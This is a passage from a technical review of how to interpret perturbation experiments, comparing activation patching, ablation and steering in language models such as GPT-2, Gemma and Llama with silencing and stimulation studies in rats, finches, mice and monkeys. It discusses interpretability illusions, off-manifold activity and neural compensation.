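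Repetition is known to activate the neuron, and GPT-2's predictions in repeated text are usually right. The neuron may apply a correction that helped on average during training because copying tends to make the model overconfident. To show that the neuron tracks errors, researchers would have to find that it is more active before wrong predictions than before right ones that would have been equally confident without it.

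Entropy is also an imperfect measure of doubt about an answer, since it is high whenever many continuations would be acceptable. Stolfo and colleagues call it a rough proxy for confidence. For the same reason, the fall in entropy on CoQA doesn't show that the neurons had flattened predictions more for wrong answers than for right ones.

These neurons are also unlikely to explain the results on Gemma. Gemma abstained when that option was the most probable, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which option is most probable. A neuron in the last MLP also can't pass a signal to later positions, because no attention head reads its output, so the signal stored at the newline must come from earlier layers. Such a neuron can affect verbal confidence only by changing the tokens the model produces.

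## The view that positive effects can mislead

The experiments described so far assume that if disturbing a signal changes a behaviour, the signal helps produce that behaviour under normal conditions. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption on two learned skills and found that it failed for both.

### Skills that survive the loss of a brain area

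Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work by the same laboratory had shown that rats keep this skill after permanent damage to motor cortex. In five trained rats, Otchy and colleagues silenced a much smaller part of motor cortex than had been damaged in the earlier work, using muscimol, the drug Lak and colleagues used in orbitofrontal cortex. The rats' movements became disorganised, and far fewer pairs of presses had the right timing. The researchers later destroyed motor cortex in one of these rats. Ten days afterwards, without any practice, it did the task as well as before the lesion.

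In five other rats, stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, although the same stimulation caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

Experiments on zebra finches produced the same pair of results. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the learned song. After researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later and sang much as before. When the researchers injected muscimol into Nif in five birds, the song broke down into something like the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected 0.3–0.5 mm above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC does not explain the breakdown.

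Otchy and colleagues suspected that HVC can produce the song without Nif but stops working properly when its usual input suddenly disappears. To test this, they destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In the four of 11 birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds sang normally again. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from the original by no more than such recordings normally drift. HVC's activity changed more when the current destroyed more of Nif, which suggests that the lost input caused the change, not the current itself.

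A simulation showed how this could happen. It treated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next, with extra excitation from Nif. Without that excitation, activity moved along the chain more slowly and often died out before the end. The chain recovered when the simulated neurons gradually adjusted their firing thresholds. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more songs after the lesion, and both changes faded over the following days. Otchy and colleagues don't exclude other mechanisms. They also did not know which downstream circuits control the skill in rats, so their explanation for the rats rests on analogy with the birds.

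The muscimol experiment on rats' confidence is open to the same objection. Orbitofrontal cortex might supply steady input to another region that converts confidence into waiting time, and that region might have malfunctioned when the input stopped. The rats' accuracy and average wait didn't change, so the disturbance was narrow, but it could have arisen in either region.

### Instructive and permissive signals

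Otchy and colleagues call a brain area instructive if it contributes information or computation that the behaviour depends on. It is permissive if its activity has to be present but carries nothing essential to the behaviour. A simple case shows why removing a signal doesn't reveal which kind it is. Let $c$ be a confidence signal, $p$ a background input and $R$ the confidence that an animal or model expresses:

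$$R = \begin{cases} g(c) & \text{if } p \ge p_0,\\ \text{disorganised} & \text{if } p < p_0.\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is instructive because $R$ rises and falls with it, while $p$ is permissive. Removing either one destroys the normal relation between confidence and behaviour.

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, designed a three-stage experiment to tell these roles apart. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex. They first silenced it on a third of trials, and the mice did much worse on those trials. They then silenced it throughout every session for six days, and by the first full day the mice had largely recovered. Finally, they went back to silencing it on a third of trials.

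If visual cortex had been only permissive, the mice should have coped with this last stage, because the area that actually controlled the behaviour would have adjusted to the missing input. Instead, the deficit returned on the first day. The adjustment does not seem to have worn off between sessions, while visual cortex was working normally, because the mice would then have started each fully silenced session badly and improved during it. In fact, they started about as well as they had finished the session before. Quintana and colleagues conclude that visual cortex normally instructs this behaviour, though other areas can stand in for it. However, the light reduced the neurons' firing by only about 80%, so some of the recovery could have relied on the remaining activity.

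Brief silencing therefore had much the same effect in finches and mice, but the follow-up experiments pointed to opposite roles. The mouse result also stretches the original definition of "instructive", which Otchy and colleagues reserve for information the system can't get elsewhere, because the mice evidently had another source. A looser definition is more useful for confidence signals, since a model can use a signal even if the same information is available elsewhere.

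A language model can't go through the same three stages, because its weights don't adjust between runs, but comparing two kinds of ablation can help identify a permissive signal. If $p$ has the same value on every question, replacing it with zero removes it, while replacing it with its average leaves it unchanged. An effect that appears under zero ablation but not under mean ablation therefore suggests a permissive signal. When mean ablation does disrupt confidence ratings, as it did at the newline in Gemma, a constant background input can't explain the effect, though an input that varies between questions without carrying confidence still could.

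Steering, which pushes $p$ up or down, gives different evidence. If $p$ were not instructive, steering would either leave the confidence ratings unchanged or disorganise them. So $p$ looks instructive if pushing it one way raises confidence and pushing it the other way lowers it. But steering may still change the ratings by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

### Activity outside its natural range

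Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, describe this risk geometrically. Each neuron has its own axis, so a pattern of activity is a point in space. The patterns that occur during a task fill only a small part of this space, which they call the intrinsic manifold. If two neurons always fire at the same rate, for example, the manifold is a diagonal line. Raising both rates equally moves activity along the line, but raising only one moves it off the line, even if each rate is still normal for that neuron.

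They compare this to studying a clock by moving its atoms. Turning a whole cogwheel shows how the clock works, but moving its atoms relative to one another mostly damages it.

A perturbation can also keep the targeted neurons on their natural manifold and still produce a combination with the rest of the brain's activity that never occurs naturally. The swaps between questions in Gemma do this, because the donor's activity at the newline is natural on its own but not alongside another question and answer. The same-confidence swaps control for this mismatch.

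Stimulation of the brain often leaves the manifold. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, researchers produced altered images to capture how stimulating about a cubic millimetre of a monkey's visual cortex changed what it saw. An image-recognition program scored only three of 20 of these images as natural. The commentary *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* suggests that timing also matters, because neural activity moves through its manifold in particular directions. A perturbation could put neurons into a familiar state at a moment when they would never normally enter it.

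The same thing happens in artificial networks. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common methods, including patching along the difference between two averages. All three produced activity that differed from natural activity by more than natural samples differ from one another. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong. If later layers ignore the direction in which the activity moved, the divergence doesn't undermine claims about the output. Other divergences activate what they call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs.

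### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can create such a pathway while appearing to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis. Their subject is a selective form of activation patching, which replaces only the part of a component's activity that lies along one direction $v$ of length 1:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \bigl(v^{\top}a' - v^{\top}a\bigr)\,v,$$

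where $a$ is the activity in the current run and $a'$ the activity in the donor run.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output:

$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3.$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. Unit $h_1$ also contains the input, but the output does not depend on it. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is always zero. An experimenter could run the network on an input of 1 and patch in activity from an input of 5.

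| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch $h_1$ alone | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch $h_2$ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch $h_3$ alone | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch makes the network behave as if its input were 5 without changing $h_3$. The two runs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, and the patch spreads that difference over $h_1$ and $h_2$. This activates $h_2$, which changes the output. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the direction carries the input to the output.

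Makelov and colleagues found a likely real case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John hand something to someone, the model predicts Mary, the name that has appeared only once. They searched for a direction in one MLP layer that would make the model switch names when patched. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the difference in logits, by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire layer slightly increased it.

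To check the direction, they split it into a part that the layer's output weights ignore and the remainder. If the direction were genuine, the remainder should work about as well by itself. It reduced the preference by only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar check, with reductions of 141% before and 128% after. (A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

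### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good explanations. They applied it to $h_3$ in the small network, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. The output weights ignore part of this direction too, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 doesn't change the output. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so by this standard 80% of the effect of $h_3$ is illusory.

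That figure depends on using the remainder at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length raises the output to 5, the full effect. But the check still can't distinguish $h_3$ from the supposedly illusory direction in this network. After rescaling, both directions have the same remainder, so both pass. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction gives an output of 2.6, which is higher than the output for $h_3$.

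Makelov and colleagues say that the labels in this example are artificial, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the two directions. They think real models are different, because such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Taken at face value, their patching results would also imply that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components carries the signal, which they consider implausible. Wu and colleagues regard such findings as facts about how networks distribute information, and see no reason to call them illusions.

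The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. A change in logits can look large when the model's preference was weak. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component matters if patching it halves the preference, even if the answer seldom changes. The average preference in their data was strong, about 33 to 1, which supports them on this point.

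Wu and colleagues are more convincing about a further experiment, on factual recall. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so much freedom, a search will find some direction that produces the desired answer. Testing on examples not used in the search would have shown whether the direction generalized.

The steering vectors for Gemma are less prone to this problem, because they are differences between averages and did not come from a search for directions that changed the ratings. A unit that never varies, like $h_2$, has the same value in both averages, so its entry in the difference is zero. In a linear network, adding a vector computed this way can only reproduce the average natural change in the output.

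### When an average difference misleads

Transformers are not linear, and Grant and colleagues constructed a case where the difference of averages also wakes a silent unit. Four numbers $a$ feed three units. Each unit takes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network assigns the input to class A if the total $s$ is above zero and to class B if not:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75a_1 + 0.25a_2 + 0.5a_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; a_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4),\\ s &= u_1 + u_2 + u_3. \end{aligned}$$

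Each class has two natural states. The class A average minus the class B average is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding this difference to each class B state gives the last two rows.

| State | Activity $a$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
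| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B states into A, as intended, but the output alone doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. In case 1, steering works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. In case 2, it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for a natural A state.

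Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and checking whether the effect survives. In this example it doesn't, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. But the test is too strict, because the nearest mixture for both steered states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network doesn't classify even this average of its own A states as A. The test therefore rejects case 2 along with case 1. Checking which normally silent units become active, which they also recommend, does separate the two cases.

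They then extend the network to show that a steered state can produce a normal output in one context and an abnormal one in another. When the context signal is below 0.75, the network classifies the steered input from case 1 as class A. Between 0.75 and 1, it assigns that input to a third class that no natural input would reach at those values. A confidence vector could likewise have the expected effects on trivia questions but unexpected ones under a different prompt.

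Keeping activity closer to its natural range may help. When Grant and colleagues fitted directions in a 7-billion-parameter model, they added a penalty for divergence from natural activity. Small penalties reduced the divergence without making the interventions less successful. In small artificial tasks, directions that caused less divergence also worked better on cases outside their training set. But Grant and colleagues note that even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway.

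### Erasing a failure signal in medical questions

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a harmful ablation in a real model. Llama-3.1-8B answered each medical exam question ten times, reasoning at length. Liu classed a failed attempt as overthinking if the model usually got that question right. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always giving the more common label.

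Liu then took $d$, a vector of length 1 along the difference between the average activity for correct answers and for overthinking, and erased it at layer 16:

$$h' = h - (d^{\top}h)\,d.$$

Erasing $d$ lowered accuracy on 1,273 questions by 3.6 percentage points, correcting 131 answers but making 177 correct ones wrong. If $d$ only marked failures, erasing it should have done no harm. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing $d$ lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, whereas erasing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average. The most harmful random direction lowered it by 2.0 points.

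Liu leaves two explanations open. The failure signal may share its direction with other information the model needs for the task, so that erasing one damages the other. Or the model may need the direction itself to reason correctly. About 88% of the direction (by squared length) lies along one common to all the kinds of failure Liu studied, which fits the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second.

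A third possibility is that the loss occurs because erasure sets the activity along $d$ to zero, which may not be a normal value there. Random directions are a weak control for this. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically carries a tiny share of the activity, so erasing it barely changes the vector. A better control would erase directions that carry as much activity as $d$, or replace the activity along $d$ with its average. Liu also tried a version of the direction that adjusts for ordinary variation within each group, and the loss shrank to a statistically insignificant 2.1 points.

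Liu tried to correct the failures by steering, using 29 combinations of method, layer and dose, and none reliably improved accuracy. Most of the targeted versions changed it by less than two points, while adding the direction common to all failures cut it by 12.1 points. The interventions were strong enough to affect the answers. A typical push was about 17% of the length of the residual stream, compared with at most 6% in the Gemma abstention study, and 38–56% of answers changed in the three conditions that Liu examined closely.

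The same code could steer a different behaviour. On 50 borderline requests, pushing Llama towards refusal raised the number it refused from four to as many as nine, while the opposite push made no clear difference. A small network trained to adjust each state individually raised medical accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. So the information is somewhat useful for correcting answers, but adding the same vector on every question doesn't exploit it. The information is also useful without any intervention, since withholding the 40% of answers that a correctness probe rated least reliable left accuracy on the rest 5.5 points higher.

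### What controls can rule out

These cases are reasons to use better controls more than reasons to reject perturbation itself. Makelov and colleagues, for instance, present their direction in the residual stream as a success. Each of the main artefacts needs a different control.

| Possible artefact | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drug or current reaches a neighbouring area | Inject or stimulate just outside the target | Disturbance of connected areas further away |
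| A downstream area depends on steady input | Mean ablation in a model; repeated and sustained silencing in an animal | Background input that varies from trial to trial |
| Any disturbance of this size would change the behaviour | An equally large push in another direction or at another token | Whether later components are equally sensitive to both |
| Activity leaves its natural range | Smaller doses, natural donor activity, a check for newly active units | Unnatural combinations with the rest of the network |
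| A search found a direction that merely works | New examples, or a direction found without reference to the behaviour | Hidden pathways that nonlinear units open |

The studies of confidence already include several of these controls. Kumaran and colleagues used neighbouring tokens, same-confidence donors and weak doses, so a general disturbance is a poor explanation of their results.

Fetsch and colleagues ran a control that none of the language model studies matches. They added real motion to the display, which had much the same effect as the electrical current. Real motion reaches the brain through the eyes, so it can't push neurons into states that vision never produces. The current may well have done so, but the similarity of the two effects suggests that this hardly affected the main result. A language model study could include an equivalent control by changing the model's confidence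 through the text it reads, for example by adding evidence for an answer, and comparing the effect with that of steering.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Good controls can establish that a signal affects a behaviour by its normal route, but not what the signal contributes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call these causal relevance and causal role, and use the finches to show how much the two can differ. Jazayeri and Afraz make the point with an old riddle. If a radio becomes noisy after someone removes a transistor, that doesn't mean the transistor's job was to reduce noise.

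Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and deriving predictions that would not follow from other operations. The predictions should cover when and where the effect appears, which later quantities change, and which stay the same.

The signal at Gemma's newline could be an estimate of whether the answer is right, a readiness to commit to the answer, or a general setting for how high the ratings run. In all three cases, steering the signal upwards raises stated confidence. The results should differ, however, when researchers replace the signal on every question with its average. If the signal is a general setting that hardly varies between questions, the ratings should stay much the same. If it is an estimate of correctness, they should become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If it is a readiness to commit, they should mainly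 become worse at predicting abstention.

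## The view that null effects can mislead: compensation in the brain

When silencing a brain area leaves a behaviour unchanged, the behaviour may still depend on that area. Neuroscientists have argued this about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the monkey's parietal cortex. While a monkey watches moving dots, LIP neurons gradually raise or lower their firing, and they do so faster when the motion is stronger, as they would if they were adding up the evidence. Kiani and Shadlen found a signal of certainty in LIP neurons. If monkeys can make these decisions without LIP, one of the best-known confidence signals in the brain may be a copy that the rest of the brain doesn't use.

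### Silencing LIP and MT

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP with MT, the motion-sensitive area that researchers stimulated in the confidence studies. Two monkeys watched a cluster of 19 small drifting patterns for about a second, judged the net direction, and answered by looking at one of two targets.

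The researchers first measured each neuron's choice probability, which is the AUROC for predicting the monkey's choice from that neuron's firing when the display is identical. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT (chance is 0.5).

They then silenced each area with muscimol and fitted a curve to the choices:

$$P(\text{choose the target opposite the silenced side}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}.$$

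Here $x$ is the strength of motion towards that target, $\beta$ is the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and $\alpha$ is its bias. In six sessions with MT silenced, sensitivity fell by 68.5%. It returned to normal when the researchers moved the display to a part of the visual field the silenced neurons didn't cover, so the drug had not just made the monkeys drowsy. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by a statistically insignificant 3.7%, and the bias didn't measurably change.

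The monkeys therefore seemed able to do without LIP, the area that predicted their choices better. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP may receive its decision signal as feedback from elsewhere, or that the signal may emerge from long training. The strong correlation would then be unsurprising, because a neuron that receives a copy of the finished decision can predict the choice well without contributing to it. A single MT neuron predicts the choice only weakly because it supplies one noisy piece of evidence among many.

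In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) found signals that fit this description in two visual areas, MT and V4. They recorded local field potentials, voltage fluctuations that partly reflect an area's inputs and persist when its neurons stop firing. Fluctuations between 70 and 150 Hz predicted the monkeys' choices before muscimol, with a choice probability of 0.521, but did no better than chance afterwards. Fluctuations between 30 and 70 Hz predicted choices about equally well before (0.526) and after (0.521). This lower-frequency signal must have come from outside the area, since the local neurons were silent. Those neurons might still have acted on this input when they could fire, so the result doesn't prove that the signal was useless before muscimol.

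Katz and colleagues also tried to show that their null result was real. In every session, they used electrodes a millimetre from the injection to confirm that neurons had stopped firing. The drug did affect the monkeys' choices in a simpler task, in which they could look towards either of two remembered locations. They chose the location opposite the silenced side about 9% less often.

To look for compensation, the researchers tracked accuracy within and across sessions, and in 13 sessions they tested the monkeys while still infusing the drug. They found no sign of an early deficit that later disappeared. In six more experiments, they put both targets on the side of space that the silenced hemisphere mainly handles, so that the other hemisphere's LIP would be less able to help. Performance still did not clearly change. They concede that other areas working in parallel may have made LIP unnecessary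 for this task.

### A bias that faded while the neurons stayed silent

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, 2022). They first mapped the neurons that keep firing while a monkey plans an eye movement, and found them across a strip 6–10 mm long and 3–7 mm deep. In three monkeys they usually injected 20 microlitres of muscimol, compared with 5–12 in Katz and colleagues' experiments, and estimated that they silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex. In a fourth monkey they used engineered receptors instead. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

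In the first 100 trials after the first silencing, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. Across the sessions with a clear bias, they were initially right on only about 60% of trials when that target was correct, and on 80–100% when the other one was. The bias shrank over the next few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, though in one monkey this trend was only borderline significant. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened from session to session. Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout.

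At the end of their sessions, two of the monkeys also chose between two equal pieces of fruit, one on each side. They still strongly preferred the piece on the same side as the silenced hemisphere, so the drug was evidently still affecting their behaviour after the bias in their decisions had faded.

These results show that LIP can influence decisions, but they support less strongly the idea that it accumulates evidence for them. Bias, $\alpha$, changed consistently, while effects on sensitivity, $\beta$, varied between monkeys. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that the other hemisphere's LIP also represents the evidence for both choices, so silencing one side might mainly tilt the balance between them. But parietal damage is also known to make animals neglect one side of space, which could produce the same tilt.

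The monkeys may also have recovered by learning to correct for the tilt, because it led to wrong answers, which earned no juice. In that case, no other area need have taken over LIP's work. The fruit test can't rule out such learning, because both pieces were equally good and a monkey lost nothing by always taking the same side.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Jeurissen and colleagues think the smaller injections left many relevant neurons active. The effect would then have been weaker, and neurons at the edge of the silenced tissue could have compensated sooner. In one session they injected only 8 microlitres, and the bias did not appear. This supports their explanation, but it was a single session, the fourth in a monkey whose bias was already weakening across sessions. In the monkey with engineered receptors, a higher dose of the activating drug produced a larger bias. Katz and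 colleagues had found no relation between the amount of muscimol and its effect, though their doses may already have been producing close to the drug's maximum effect.

Averaging over whole sessions can't account for the null result by itself. If a bias shrank steadily to zero over 500 trials, its average over the first 409 trials, the median session length in the earlier experiment, would still be 59% of its initial size. For the explanation to work, the initial effect must also have been smaller or the compensation faster. To test this explanation, researchers would have to repeat the original motion task in the same monkeys with small and large injections. Jeurissen and colleagues don't know which neurons compensated, but the candidates include the rest of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere, and areas in the frontal lobe.

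Other explanations don't involve compensation. The conspicuous drifting patterns may have let the monkeys answer without adding up evidence over time, and Jeurissen and colleagues see little reason to expect LIP to matter in that case. A University of Chicago experiment, described in Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, found that LIP matters more for interpreting an image than for planning the response to it. Katz and colleagues placed a response target in the affected part of the visual field, and they acknowledged that placing the moving display there might give a different result.

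The null result may also depend on whether the animal controls the timing of its decision. *Time-adaptive modulation of evidence evaluation in rat posterior parietal cortex* describes rats that could respond as soon as they detected a change. Silencing parietal cortex reduced both their hit rate and their false alarms, so the rats may just have become less willing to respond.

### Suppressing motion neurons during confidence judgements

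Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, tested whether compensation affects confidence as well as choice. Two monkeys did the sure-reward task from the microstimulation experiment. The researchers gave MT neurons a light-driven pump that suppresses firing. On a random half of trials, they shone light from an optical fibre onto a small cluster of these neurons, within about half a millimetre of the fibre's tip.

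On average the light reduced firing by a third, but the reduction varied greatly from trial to trial. Behaviour clearly shifted only when the reduction exceeded about 45%. On those trials, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction less often, as though the dots had lost 2.1 percentage points of coherence in that direction. The coherence at which they most often took the sure reward shifted the same way, by 2.9 points. These shifts fit a first-order account, as the effects of microstimulation did.

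MT firing is weakly correlated with choice even without the light, so selecting the trials in which the neurons fired least could by itself produce a bias. Fetsch and colleagues therefore sorted trials without light in the same way. The shift in those trials was several times smaller and not statistically significant.

The effects also depended on when the researchers measured them. The table gives the shifts in percentage points of coherence, with positive values for shifts in the predicted direction. The first two rows come from the ten longest sessions, and all four rows cover only trials on which firing fell by more than 25%.

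| Trials | Shift in choice | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 trials of a session | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Later trials | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Short displays, first 500 trials | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Long displays, first 500 trials | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The light still suppressed the neurons later in the session, reducing firing by 40% on average, compared with 28% earlier. But when the researchers analysed each session as a whole, most showed no reliable effect on behaviour. Anyone who looked only at the whole-session averages might have concluded that these neurons contribute to neither choice nor confidence.

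The loss of the effect when displays lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds is harder to explain. Suppose that motion of coherence $C$ adds evidence at a rate $kC$ and the light removes evidence at a rate $b$. After a time $t$ the total is

$$x = (kC - b)\,t.$$

The monkey's choices split evenly when $x = 0$, which happens at $C = b/k$ regardless of how long the display lasts, so on this simple account, suppression should shift choices by the same amount for short and long displays. The researchers mixed the durations at random, so the monkeys could not have prepared differently for a long display. The light also suppressed early firing equally for both durations.

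Fetsch and colleagues propose that areas reading MT's output detect something abnormal about the suppressed activity within a few tenths of a second and rely on other neurons instead. Later in the session, these areas would rely on the other neurons from the start of each trial. The researchers call this account speculative. Learning from rewards is an unlikely alternative, because the monkeys earned about 4% more reward on trials with the light than on trials without it.

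By contrast, when the researchers reanalysed data from one of the monkeys, they found that the effects of microstimulation on choice and confidence stayed steady throughout the session. Brains may compensate more easily for missing activity than for added activity, although the two experiments also used different methods, light in one and electric current in the other.

### Silencing two areas together

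Silencing brain area A may have no effect because A does nothing for the task, or because another area, B, can do the same job. Silencing A and B together can distinguish these cases.

| Arrangement | Silence A | Silence B | Silence both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is irrelevant and B does the work | No deficit | Deficit | Same deficit as B alone |
| Either A or B is enough | No deficit | No deficit | Deficit |
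| Neither contributes | No deficit | No deficit | No deficit |

The effect of silencing both areas has to be compared with the effect of silencing B alone, because a deficit after silencing both doesn't implicate A if silencing B would have caused it anyway.

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, made this comparison in mice that had to remember a planned movement. Neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres fired differently depending on which movement was coming. This difference quickly returned after the researchers silenced one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain the plan without the other. The plan therefore exists in two copies, and the intact copy normally restores the disrupted one.

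*Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021) showed that behaviour might reveal little of this recovery. Mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right. Briefly silencing one hemisphere lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 77.3%. By the end of the wait, the difference in firing between left and right trials had recovered to an average of 78% of its normal size.

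In some mice, silencing the left hemisphere also abolished the choice signal in the right, and the signal did not recover afterwards. The best predictor of recovery was how much of its choice signal the untouched hemisphere retained while the other was silent. Across the recorded sessions, Chen and colleagues could decode the upcoming choice from either hemisphere when both were working, so decoding a second copy of a signal doesn't show that the copy can stand in for the first. When mice instead learned the task with the pole on their other side, the right hemisphere tended to drive the left.

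Silencing two areas also disturbs more tissue, which might cause a deficit by itself or disrupt a third area, as the loss of Nif disrupted HVC in Otchy and colleagues' finches. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* includes a partial control for this. Silencing two forelimb areas in mice impaired performance more than silencing either one, even when the researchers used weaker light for the pair. They could not tell whether the two areas had been doing the same work all along or whether one had compensated for the loss of the other. Either possibility would make an experiment on one area misleading, but only the second requires the brain to change how it works.

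### When compensation can explain any null result

Compensation does occur, but invoking it can make a claim impossible to refute with perturbation experiments. Someone convinced that LIP accumulates evidence could count every deficit as confirmation and attribute every null result to compensation by another area.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a null result should matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that an animal uses an area, and a 5% chance of a false positive if it doesn't. If $q$ is the chance of a null result when the animal does use the area, then

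$$P(\text{used}\mid\text{null}) = \frac{q}{q + 0.95}.$$

If an experiment would detect the area's role 80% of the time, $q$ is 0.2, and a null result lowers the probability that the animal uses the area from 50% to 17%. If compensation hides half of the effects the experiment could otherwise detect, $q$ is 0.6 and the probability falls only to 39%. If compensation hides all of them, leaving only false positives, $q$ is 0.95 and the probability stays at 50%.

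So the possibility of compensation weakens a null result without making it worthless, and researchers need to estimate $q$ before they see the outcome. Researchers who would have treated a deficit as informative cannot consistently argue, after a null result, that compensation would have hidden any deficit. Jeurissen and colleagues are right that "causation does not imply necessity", but a null result in LIP should still lower one's confidence that LIP plays a causal role.

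### Independent evidence of compensation

A claim of compensation is testable when it predicts something besides the absence of a deficit, such as an early deficit that fades while the silencing continues, or a change in the activity of a particular substitute. The strongest test is to silence that substitute after the animal has recovered. If the substitute was compensating, the deficit should return, whereas silencing it before the recovery should have had little effect on the same behaviour.

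Sato, Itokazu and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, come close to this standard. They trained mice to move their eyes towards a light, then silenced part of the motor cortex in one hemisphere for a second when the light appeared. On the first day, the mice moved their eyes towards the opposite side within that second on 7.1% of trials with silencing and 40.4% without. About six days later, they did so on 44.5% of trials with silencing and 52.7% without.

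The researchers also imaged the same neurons in the other hemisphere before the first silencing and after the recovery. The number that preferred the recovered movement rose from 18 to 69, while the number that preferred the opposite movement fell from 78 to 40. Mice that had extra training without silencing didn't show this change. When the researchers then silenced both hemispheres, the recovered movement failed again. In their earlier work, silencing one hemisphere had not significantly affected movements towards its own side, so the mice seem to have started depending on the second hemisphere only during the recovery.

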